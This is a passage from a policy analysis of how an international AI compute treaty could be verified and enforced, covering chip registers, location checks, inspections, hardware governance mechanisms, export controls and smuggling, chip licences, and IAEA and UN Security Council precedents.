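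A register also goes out of date when owners move or resell chips. Location checks would help keep it accurate. A trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a random message, which the chip signs with a secret key built into its hardware and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so the response time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Light travels about 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds, so if the answer arrives within that time, the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. A slow answer gives much less information about the chip's location, because network delays may have caused it.

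The method is cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the original proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, put the cost at under $1 million for several years. Later estimates are higher. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* estimates 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the upper figure would buy only about 400 H100 chips.

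Researchers disagree about how much location checks would achieve. Chips in transit or in a warehouse cannot respond to a check, and the result is only as trustworthy as the landmark servers and the chip's key. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends combining location checks with physical inspections. But according to the report, the checks have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention, and they would mainly produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive.

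Location checks are starting to be used in practice, though to enforce American export controls and not a treaty. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia will require certain "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use software that verifies the identity and location of its products for audits by the Commerce Department. A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of location verification for exported AI chips. The industry's association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Congressman Bill Foster says that Nvidia's own representatives told him they could track the chips. An international agency would need access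 to the same data or landmark servers of its own, and China would hardly accept a system whose data only Nvidia and the US government could read.

### Inspections and the search for hidden sites

Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with the register, but a match is weak evidence because labels can be copied. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men had already shipped the real servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels. Inspectors therefore need to switch machines on and verify the identity of a sample of chips using their built-in cryptographic keys.

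Inspections also need to come with little warning. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill allows "periodic" inspections, which might give owners time to move equipment beforehand. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the authority instead pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy. Data centres already replace faulty chips, about 0.45 per cent a year in one fleet of 1,056, so removing a few more would cause little disruption. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, but CSET considers mail-in checks less robust than location checks.

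None of these methods works on an undeclared site. To find one, the agency would look for signs of heat and electricity use. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which stands out on a building of only 2,000 square metres. Smaller sites are harder to spot. One with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

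In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. They stress that this is a single study with public data, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But the operators in the study were not trying to hide their data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a government could conceal even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult.

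Electricity records have a similar limit. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, so inspectors could visit them all. But between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than a tenth of a megawatt, which is about what 100 H100s use, and millions of ordinary businesses draw about as much. Even 10,000 is more than three times the number of field verifications the IAEA makes in a year.

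By these figures, the larger limit is much easier to check than the smaller one. Completing a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than a year takes about 8,000 chips or more, close to the size at which satellites become useful. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only 79 chips for a year, far too few to identify with satellites or electricity meters. A treaty with the lower limit would depend almost entirely on the register and on people who disclose violations.

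### Six layers of verification

Once the agency has found the chips, it has to determine how their owners use them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent sources of evidence, or layers, so that the system still works if one fails.

| Layer | What it observes | What it could miss | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of the code, data and models on each chip | Work on chips whose security the owner has broken | Partly on sale, but too weak against a state |
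| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Work within a single server; encrypted traffic without the key | Strongest form needs redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power use, temperature, electromagnetic signals | Work small enough to fall within measurement error | Could fit existing chips; analysis unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Projects run by a few loyal people | Could start soon |
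| Interviews with staff | Contradictions and slips | Convincing lies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages, computer intrusions | Well-guarded projects | In use, but outsiders cannot check the evidence |

The most precise evidence would come from the chips themselves. A feature called secure boot lets a chip run only approved basic software, which could make it sign a record of each job. Another, Confidential Computing, lets an agency test a company's model without receiving the model, because the test runs on a protected processor that returns only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic. But researchers with little money have repeatedly broken the security of leading companies' chips, and manufacturers cannot repair a hardware flaw after production. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.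 China and the United States would also have to trust records from each other's chips.

**Taps.** Network taps are separate devices that avoid part of this problem, because both governments could inspect their simple design and watch their manufacture. The taps would copy a sample of the data that chips exchange, and analysts would compare it with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster, without requiring the two sides to trust the same processor. These recordings would provide only raw evidence of how owners use their chips, and the proposal does not cover undeclared clusters.

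**Sensors and repeated work.** Power meters cannot identify a model, but they can help estimate how much work the chips did. To check what the work was, a developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data used between them. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from one copy to the next, and see whether they get nearly the same result. If 5 per cent of the intervals were false, a sample of 60 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one:

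1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

Checks have to allow for small differences, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines. A cheat might try to stay within that tolerance while inventing records of training that never took place, and researchers have only partial defences against this.

The inspectors would do the repeat runs on a small "trusted cluster". The agency would supply and operate the computers, while the developer's government would control the room and check what leaves it. The agency could then rely on the result, and the developer would know that its model stays inside. Finally, the agency would compare the total from the power meters with the total for the declared work. If the chips did much more work than was declared, the declarations are incomplete.

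Large projects also have many witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. With 20 people it would be 18 per cent. A government hiding a project would choose people less likely to talk, and it will need fewer of them as AI takes over more of the research. Employees can come forward more easily if they regularly meet inspectors in private and know what their employer has declared.

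National intelligence services would probably supply much of the rest of the evidence, as they do for the IAEA, which has often learned of violations from member states. Smaller countries could not check this evidence themselves, but they might still believe it in a treaty between rivals, since the United States and China would each have a strong reason to expose the other's cheating.

The layers are less independent at an undeclared site. Taps and power meters work only where someone has installed them, and old chips carry no tamper-proof controls. For existing stock, the fourth task therefore depends mainly on informants, intelligence services and surviving sales records. Baker and his colleagues also consider only the use of thousands of chips for several months. Three thousand H100s running for 90 days perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues,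 so confidence in the six layers does not extend to enforcing that limit.

### Training, ordinary use and distributed runs

Many treaties would ban large training runs but let companies keep serving customers with existing models, so the agency would have to tell the two apart. Training usually involves steadier power use and more traffic between chips, and software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). That result came from cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the software against users who disguise their work.

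Even 95 per cent accuracy would produce many false alarms. If a data centre ran 10,000 jobs and 10 were forbidden, software that classified 95 per cent of each kind correctly would flag nine or ten of the forbidden jobs and about 500 harmless ones. Inspectors could use it to decide where to look but not to accuse anyone. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its training producing answers, so training is also becoming harder to distinguish from serving customers. A treaty that also restricted the everyday use of existing models would need much wider monitoring, because running a model takes relatively few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts high confidence in compliance only if the agency monitors virtually every relevant cluster.

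Some proposals would limit the speed of connections between groups of chips, so that owners could run models for customers but not combine the groups for a large training run. Inspectors could check these limits by examining the cables and switches, but no manufacturer sells chips with the limits built in. Better training methods are also making such limits less useful. Companies have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents, over ordinary internet connections. Nobody knows whether this method can work for the largest models.

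Distributed training means an agency must look for many small sites instead of one large one. Ignoring losses from slow connections, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year would take about 500 sites of 16 H100s each, whereas a run of 10²⁴ would take five. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) makes assumptions that favour the authorities: slow home internet connections, 16 chips per site, and a regulator who monitors traffic, power and heat and inspects suspicious buildings. It considers only the initial training of a model, because later stages such as reinforcement learning are easier to distribute. A low limit on initial training is therefore vulnerable to evasion through distributed training, and a limit on post-training is even more vulnerable.

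Ansari cites Mueller's broader sceptical argument that AI runs on ordinary distributed computing, so governing it would require control of all computing, which is unrealistic at best. This goes too far for the largest runs, which still need millions of chip-days and therefore a great many specialised chips. Buying, housing and operating these chips at hundreds of addresses would also involve more suppliers and employees, any of whom might reveal the operation. The objection is much harder to answer for small runs.

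### What exists today

Ansari reviewed the engineering literature and rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware, some of which are ready in one form but not in another.

| Readiness in April 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|
| In use or ready to use | Cloud companies' billing records; rough power monitoring; physical inspection; export controls |
| Needs engineering but no new research | Chip registers; location checks by software; identity checks on cloud customers |
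| Needs research; no working prototype | Secure FLOP counters; proof of how a developer trained a model; sealed monitoring processors; off-switches in chips |
| Only an idea | Training runs that start only when several governments approve them cryptographically; chips with built-in network limits |

National regulators can order companies to cooperate, so they could use the mechanisms in the first two rows. A treaty between rivals mostly needs those in the third row. The main exceptions are physical inspection and power monitoring, which are available and suit a treaty. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further ahead than they have disclosed.

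The FLOP counter is the clearest example of a feature that exists but falls short of treaty standard. The H100 already contains counters that track its operations, but Nvidia built them to help programmers find faults, and an owner with access to the chip's firmware could interfere with them. A secure version might put a separate processor in a sealed case that erases its keys if anyone opens it. Another design spreads 10,000 tiny security circuits across the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, they would use half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors, though Ansari doubts that circuits so small could also resist physical attack. Confidential Computing on the H100 also falls short, because it does not yet work across many chips at once, and training a leading model takes thousands.

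No hardware will withstand a determined government with a specialised laboratory. Ansari argues that it is enough for tampering to leave traces that inspectors can find later, as with the IAEA's seals, because a laboratory can open and alter one chip but hardly thousands. A government could do more damage by planting a weakness in the design or at the factory, because every chip in the series would contain it.

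### Confidence, intrusion, time and money

Stronger evidence generally requires the agency to see more. Location checks show only where a chip is. Power meters reveal little about a company's methods, but their margin of error can hide small runs. Narrowing that margin might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate. Records from the chips could settle most doubts, but they involve the code, data and model weights that companies guard most closely.

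Confidential tests reduce this conflict but don't remove it. If a sealed computer outputs only "pass" or "fail", the developer reveals almost nothing about its model, but the inspectors cannot follow up an odd result with a new test. Human auditors could run new tests, but they would learn something about the model each time. Baker and his colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually run these tests instead, because the agency could erase their memory afterwards. Both sides would first have to trust the auditing model, and testing it raises the same problems as testing the models it would examine.

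Monitoring also becomes more intrusive as the compute limit falls. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the agency can largely confine itself to big companies and a few hundred or thousand sites, but with a limit of 10²⁴ it would have to track chip purchases by universities, hospitals and small firms. A register of all their chips could help a repressive government or a commercial rival. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist controls run by the few countries that make them.

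Some measures could begin soon. IAPS thought location checks might take as little as six months to introduce, and Avellar and Grunewald allow about a year for their methods. Inspectors, whistleblower programmes and interviews need staff and legal powers more than technology. Scher and colleagues therefore plan to start with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, and later replace some of the inspectors with hardware controls.

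The secure hardware would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for research and development, then another four years until enough of the new chips are in use. If work had begun when the study appeared in April 2026, the mechanisms would become widespread sometime between late 2031 and 2034. A few governments could demand such features because chip manufacturing is concentrated, but Ansari estimates that this concentration may last until about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones.

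Spending has lagged behind that schedule. Baker and his colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for sealed monitoring hardware in 2024, and another $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware mechanisms in 2025. They want governments and charities to pay for prototypes, test them at willing companies, and then invite the best available attackers, including intelligence agencies, to try to break them before anyone orders millions of them.

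## Access to chips as reward and penalty

The concentration that makes AI chips practical to register also gives the governments that supply them a possible penalty. They can refuse to sell to a country that breaks the rules and keep supplying one with a clean record. The argument for using chips in this way has four premises:

1. Frontier AI takes a large number of advanced chips.
2. Only a few companies, in a few countries, can make them.
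3. Those countries will act together when the agency reports a breach.
4. Chips become outdated so fast that a country without new ones soon feels the loss.

A ban on sales takes nothing away from a country that already owns chips, so much depends on the fourth premise.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, the fullest version of the argument, copies the export rule in Article III of the NPT. Members would promise not to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the International AI Agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. They would also apply those safeguards at home and keep track of their own chips. A country that lost its certification could buy chips again once it had returned to compliance. Belfield wants the ban to cover only top data-centre chips and the equipment used to make them. Fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips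 fall into this category, so a country under the ban could still import phones, cars and ordinary computers.

Belfield expects governments to build the agreement in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and companies report every transfer to a registry. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start with.
2. Sellers keep a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip. If a chip disappears, the last holder on the record is liable. Auditors check a random sample.
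3. Members require security features in the chips, which could include location checks, limits on networking and a way to switch chips off remotely.
4. Members withhold chips from countries that do not take part in the agency.

The first three phases would only strengthen the export controls that the United States introduced in October 2022. In the fourth, buyers would have to comply with AI safeguards to purchase chips. Belfield sees this order as an advantage because governments can build the system for reasons they already have and decide later whether to attach a treaty to it. But a treaty would need China's participation, and by then China would have been the system's main target for years.

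Belfield expects the supplier countries to join out of self-interest. A government that regulates its own developers would not want to supply chips to a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI companies with lax rules as a tax haven attracts money. Belfield also warns that a ban encourages smuggling, research into methods that need fewer chips, and new chip industries outside the agreement, and that rich importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. In 2024 Belfield judged smuggling "relatively small and insignificant" and Chinese self-sufficiency years if not decades away. Later evidence contradicts the judgement about smuggling and mostly supports the one about self-sufficiency.

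### China's own chips

Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and chips designed by Google and Amazon provide much of the rest. China has the best chance of building an independent supply but is still far behind. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. An Institute for Progress estimate, cited by the Hudson Institute, puts Huawei's production at 1 to 2 per cent of that of the whole United States.

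High-bandwidth memory is the immediate obstacle for Huawei. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei's output includes chips the company can assemble with stockpiled foreign memory, smuggled memory and slower substitutes. With Chinese memory alone, production could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese memory factories should narrow the gap by 2030, after which the weaker performance of each Huawei chip becomes the main limit.

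A small share of Nvidia's output is still a great many chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips and has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. That is only 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest AI data centre in the world. If each H100 equivalent completes 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, as in the chip-day calculations above, the site could reach the higher of the two compute limits in five weeks:

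10²⁶ ÷ (81,000 × 3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 35 days

The Horinger site could reach the lower limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, in under nine hours, but it would need six months to match the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates xAI used to train Grok 4, a frontier model. The compute used for leading language models has also grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A complete embargo could therefore keep China well behind the frontier, but not below a fixed limit on training.

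Huawei could also become a rival supplier to countries that the agency had refused to certify. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) mentions Malaysia and Egypt as markets the company is exploring. For now, though, Huawei has few chips to spare. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that it moved the training version of its next chip forward by nine months but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. The second premise looks safe for several years but less so after 2030.

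### Export controls in practice

The American chip controls are the closest test of the third premise so far. The United States restricted advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. It acted largely alone at first, and other supplier countries joined later, partly because they shared its concern about China and partly because they were its allies. None of these countries has had to enforce a ban against a friendly country on the word of an international agency.

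American policy has also changed direction several times. Epoch AI recounts that the United States began to require licences in April 2025 for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and lifted the restriction in July. China then restricted imports of the H20. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the more powerful H200 (McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*). By April 2026 the controls were looser on paper, but Epoch AI could not say how many more chips would legally reach China. In June, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that Nvidia was retreating from China and that two Chinese companies were set to dominate the country's market for AI servers.

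None of these decisions depended on how China regulated its AI developers, so Chinese companies could not earn access through good conduct. Threatening to withhold chips also puts little pressure on a government that rejects some of them to build up its own manufacturers.

### Smuggling and rented chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The figure combines two estimates. For the first, the researchers added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. They assumed that the authorities and journalists had found about a quarter of the smuggling, though they considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent possible. This method gave about 530,000. The second estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and the size of their sales,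 was about 700,000. Both have very wide margins of error, but even the low end of the combined range, 290,000, is substantial. Smuggling roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025.

Trade statistics also support this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The supplier countries therefore cannot enforce a ban without help from the countries through which chips pass, some of which earn money from the trade. They would also need China's help, since selling these chips is legal there.

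Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the US Senate Banking Committee in December 2026. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them, but conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Senators asked about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Press reports cited by Epoch AI say that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and promised to keep investigating.

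Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a leaky ban works like a heavy tax on a determined buyer. A small secret project can rely on this market, but a large company that needs hundreds of thousands of chips cannot easily do so. One Chinese dealer told the *New York Times* in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. If these were H100s, a single order could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three to five months.

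A country can also use chips without importing them. American rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing power abroad, with some restrictions on who they are and what they do. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that Chinese developers rent advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and calls this unacceptable. But an AI agency may find rented chips easier to control than imported ones. Ansari rates suspending a cloud customer's account as ready to use, because cloud companies already do it. A suspension also takes effect at once, unlike a ban on imports.

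### How fast a country falls behind

AI chips seldom fail, so a country that can no longer buy them keeps nearly all its computing power. The penalty is that it falls behind as other countries add more.

The faster the world's stock of chips grows, the larger the penalty of losing access to new ones. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, 62 per cent of all capacity is less than a year old (1.6 ÷ 2.6). If a country with 100,000 H100 equivalents lost access and would otherwise have kept pace with the world, it would be 160,000 short of where it would have been after a year.

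| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock if it had kept pace | 100,000 | 260,000 | 676,000 |
| Stock after a complete ban | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of the stock it would have had | 100% | 38% | 15% |
| Share if a quarter of the lost purchases still arrive | 100% | 54% | 36% |

The last row accounts for smuggling and domestic production. After two years, a country under a ban that lets through a quarter of the chips has more than twice the computing power it would have under a complete ban.

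The penalty is larger by other measures. The record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a country whose largest site matched the record when the ban began would have a site 30 per cent as large as the record after one year and 9 per cent after two. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, partly because newer chips suit that work better. If that pace continued, the country's share of world capacity would fall to 22 per cent of its starting level after one year and 5 per cent after two.

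The penalty shrinks if growth slows. New capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they may reflect only a pause between generations of chips. Even if the world's stock only doubled each year, the country in the example would have just half its expected computing power after one year and a quarter after two.

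Belfield argues that countries cannot escape the penalty by stockpiling chips, and the same arithmetic supports this. If the country doubled its stock just before breaking the rules, it would delay its decline by less than nine months, the time the world takes to double its own. The extra 100,000 chips would cost about $3 billion at $30,000 each.

Falling behind is a different matter from losing the ability to do harm. On the estimate used earlier, better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two thirds each year. If those methods spread everywhere, the country's old chips become three times as useful each year, while the leaders gain from both methods and chips, or 2.6 × 3 = 7.8 times. A country that started level with the leaders would then trail them by about five and a half months after one year:

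12 × (1 − ln 3 ÷ ln 7.8) ≈ 5.6 months

After two years it would trail by about 11 months, though its own ability would have grown ninefold. Such a delay would be very costly for a company that fears losing customers to a better product, but a government that wants one particular dangerous capability may only have to wait.

### Chips that need a licence

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a stronger version of the lever, renewable chip licences, which would also affect chips that a country already owns. In the designs that Ansari reviews, a small circuit in each chip generates a random number and sends it to a licensing authority. The authority signs the number with a secret key and returns it with permission to do a certain amount of work. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key that the manufacturer built in. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence.

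RAND has described a scheme in which chips without a valid licence slow to 1 per cent of their normal speed. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so part of the method has a commercial precedent. The scheme would work far faster than a ban on sales. Overnight, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would drop to the computing power of 100, and a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 289 days instead of three. The owner could still finish that run within a year, so a treaty with the lower limit would need chips that stop completely.

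Whoever controls the licences could also shut down the banks, hospitals and ministries that depend on these chips, perhaps in a dispute that has nothing to do with AI. Ansari considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones, because many states would refuse to give anyone such power over them.

An attacker who stole the authority's secret key could issue licences to anybody. In one detailed design, the matching public key sits in permanent memory, so the authority could not replace it without replacing the chips. An attacker could also block the authority's servers, which would stop chips around the world as their licences ran out. Longer licences would reduce this second danger but weaken the penalty, because a violator with a 30-day licence could complete a month-long run after the agency had ruled against it. If licences lasted only one day, a two-day failure of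 the servers would halt every chip that depended on them.

Several governments could share the key, but this only changes who can abuse it. Suppose nine governments each hold a part. If all nine must sign each licence, any one of them can switch off any country's chips by refusing to sign. If five signatures are enough, a violator that holds a part needs only four allies to keep its chips running, and five hostile governments can shut down a country that has done nothing wrong. Ansari found proposals for sharing control but no detailed design.

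Licences would also not affect the chips already in use. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, none of which has a secure lock of this kind. If manufacturers began putting locks in every new chip and the stock kept growing at the present rate, locked chips would provide 85 per cent of all capacity two years later. The unlocked chips would still be enough for thousands of runs a year of 10²⁶ FLOP each.

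### Models that already exist

Anyone who has a copy of a finished model can keep it despite a ban on sales or a licensing rule for training. Many developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. The comparison is rough because effective compute differs from measured ability, but after about nine months a country that had started level with the leaders might do better to download a model than to train one on its ageing chips. Most countries start far behind and would do better to download from the first day.

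Gomes argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that restricting access may move the risk instead of reducing it. The platform Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and free programs run compressed versions of them on home computers, where no cloud company can see what users do. Removing a model's safety training is cheap. In one experiment, researchers did it with ten examples for less than $0.20. They used a closed commercial model that customers could adapt over the internet, so a ban on publishing weights would not have stopped them.

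Gomes's main example is DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that a Chinese company released in January 2025 despite American export controls. Its makers presented it as a rival to the leading closed systems. R1 shows that incomplete controls did not prevent a strong model, but it is weaker evidence about a complete ban, because Chinese companies could still buy the H20 chip legally and smuggled chips were also on sale. The companies imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s before the restriction of April 2025.

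Chips still limit how many copies of a model someone can run and how fast. This limit matters for dangers that depend on scale, such as a campaign of mass persuasion or thousands of agents probing a country's networks at once. It matters much less for a model that can guide one person through making a pathogen, because one copy is enough. Denying chips would therefore help enforce some red lines much more than others, and it would have to take effect before the dangerous model was trained.

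Gomes suggests offering alternatives, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services, so that more computing use can be monitored. An agency could adopt this as a milder penalty, allowing a country without a certificate to rent supervised computing power for its hospitals and universities but not to import chips. The country would then depend on foreign companies for essential services. According to research that Gomes cites, only 30 countries had public cloud centres with AI chips in 2024.

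### The countries that control the supply

The United States is the largest supplier and owner of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up there. If the agency ruled against an American company, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have to stop making the company's chips, memory and equipment. In purely numerical terms, the rest of the world would catch up with the United States in about a year if the American stock stopped growing and the remaining 28 per cent grew 2.6-fold in that time.

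American companies design most of the chips that other countries would buy. The US government could withhold those designs and the software that engineers everywhere use to make new ones, and the other supplier countries rely on the United States as an ally. Because each supplier can hurt the others, any of them would hesitate to act on a verdict against the United States. The only mechanism in Belfield's plan that would bind the suppliers equally is a requirement that several governments cryptographically approve each large training run, which is still only an idea.

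China presents the opposite difficulty. It has already faced much of the penalty since 2022, so the threat of a ban adds little, and the agency would have to rely on the reward. Belfield points out that the agreement would at least give China a way to regain access to chips, which the present controls do not. But American politicians would have to honour that promise. At the December hearing, Scott said of advanced chips going to China that "that door must be locked", and Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, attacked the sales as a danger to national security. The Chinese government would therefore have reason to doubt that it would ever receive chips in return for submitting to inspections.

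Control over access to chips would give the agency the most influence over countries that can afford large data centres but have no chip industry, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It could stop them from becoming havens for developers who want to avoid the red lines. The agency would have much less influence over the United States and China, whose companies are the most likely to cross a red line first.

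## What the UN could do about a breach

A government that already owns enough chips can continue a forbidden training run despite a ban on chip sales. An agency modelled on the IAEA would then refer the case to the UN Security Council, whose orders bind even states outside the treaty.

### From an inspector's report to a UN sanction

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report to the Director General, who passes their report to the 35 governments on the Board. The Board decides whether a breach has occurred and, if so, reports it to the Security Council. The Statute uses the word "shall" for these steps, so the process is automatic in theory, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*. But governments can slow it down because the Statute sets no deadline for the Board's decision. The Board may also take its steps one at a time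 instead of together, according to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*.

The Board took nearly three years to report Iran in the early 2000s. In 2009 an international commission criticised the delay and wanted the agency to confine itself to technical judgments and leave politics to the Council. The Arms Control Association later published an article defending the Board on the grounds that the Statute requires it to judge more than technical facts. The commission's proposal would be hard to apply to AI, because even the inspectors may disagree about whether a model has crossed a red line.

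A referral does not oblige the Security Council to act. A measure passes only if at least nine of the Council's 15 members vote for it and none of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) votes against it. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order sanctions or, if it considers them inadequate, authorise force.

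### Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria

The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) counted six cases of non-compliance with nuclear safeguards. The UN Security Council acted fastest against Iraq. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Board found Iraq in breach on 18 July 1991, and 28 days later the Council demanded that Iraq disclose all its weapons programmes and give inspectors unrestricted access. But Iraq had just lost the Gulf War and had been under UN sanctions since it invaded Kuwait the year before.

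North Korea refused a special inspection and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board referred the case to the Council, which only called on North Korea to reconsider. A deal with the United States froze the country's plutonium programme from 1994 until late 2002. North Korea then declared its withdrawal in January 2003, and the Board referred it again in February. On 9 October 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb. The Council imposed its first sanctions over the nuclear programme five days later, more than thirteen years after the first referral.

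The Board found Iran in breach in September 2005 and referred it to the Security Council on 4 February 2006. The Council first ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, then imposed sanctions on 23 December. The sanctions led to negotiations and, in 2015, to an agreement in which Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. As Wasil recounts, the United States substantially weakened that agreement in 2018 by leaving it and reimposing its own sanctions.

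On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. The draft resolution, quoted in PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog censures Iran*, cited Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material at several sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. The Board did not refer the case to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, when it voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Russia and China both voted against, so the Council is unlikely to act.

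In September 2013 the Security Council required Syria to give up its chemical weapons and decided to impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria disobeyed. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded in August 2016 that Syrian forces had used chlorine as a weapon, but Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, which was about the strongest penalty they could impose on their own. According to Wasil, the United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the OPCW opened no official investigation.

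### Faster than diplomacy

An AI developer could do a lot of work in the time these cases took. Based on the chip-day figures used earlier, 100,000 H100s can complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 29 days.

| Case | Time taken | Runs of 10²⁶ FLOP that 100,000 H100s could complete |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991: finding to the Council's demand | 28 days | Almost 1 |
| Iran, 2006: referral to first sanctions | 322 days | 11 |
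| Iran, 2025–26: finding to referral | 454 days | 15 |
| North Korea, 1993–2006: first referral to sanctions | 13½ years | About 170 |

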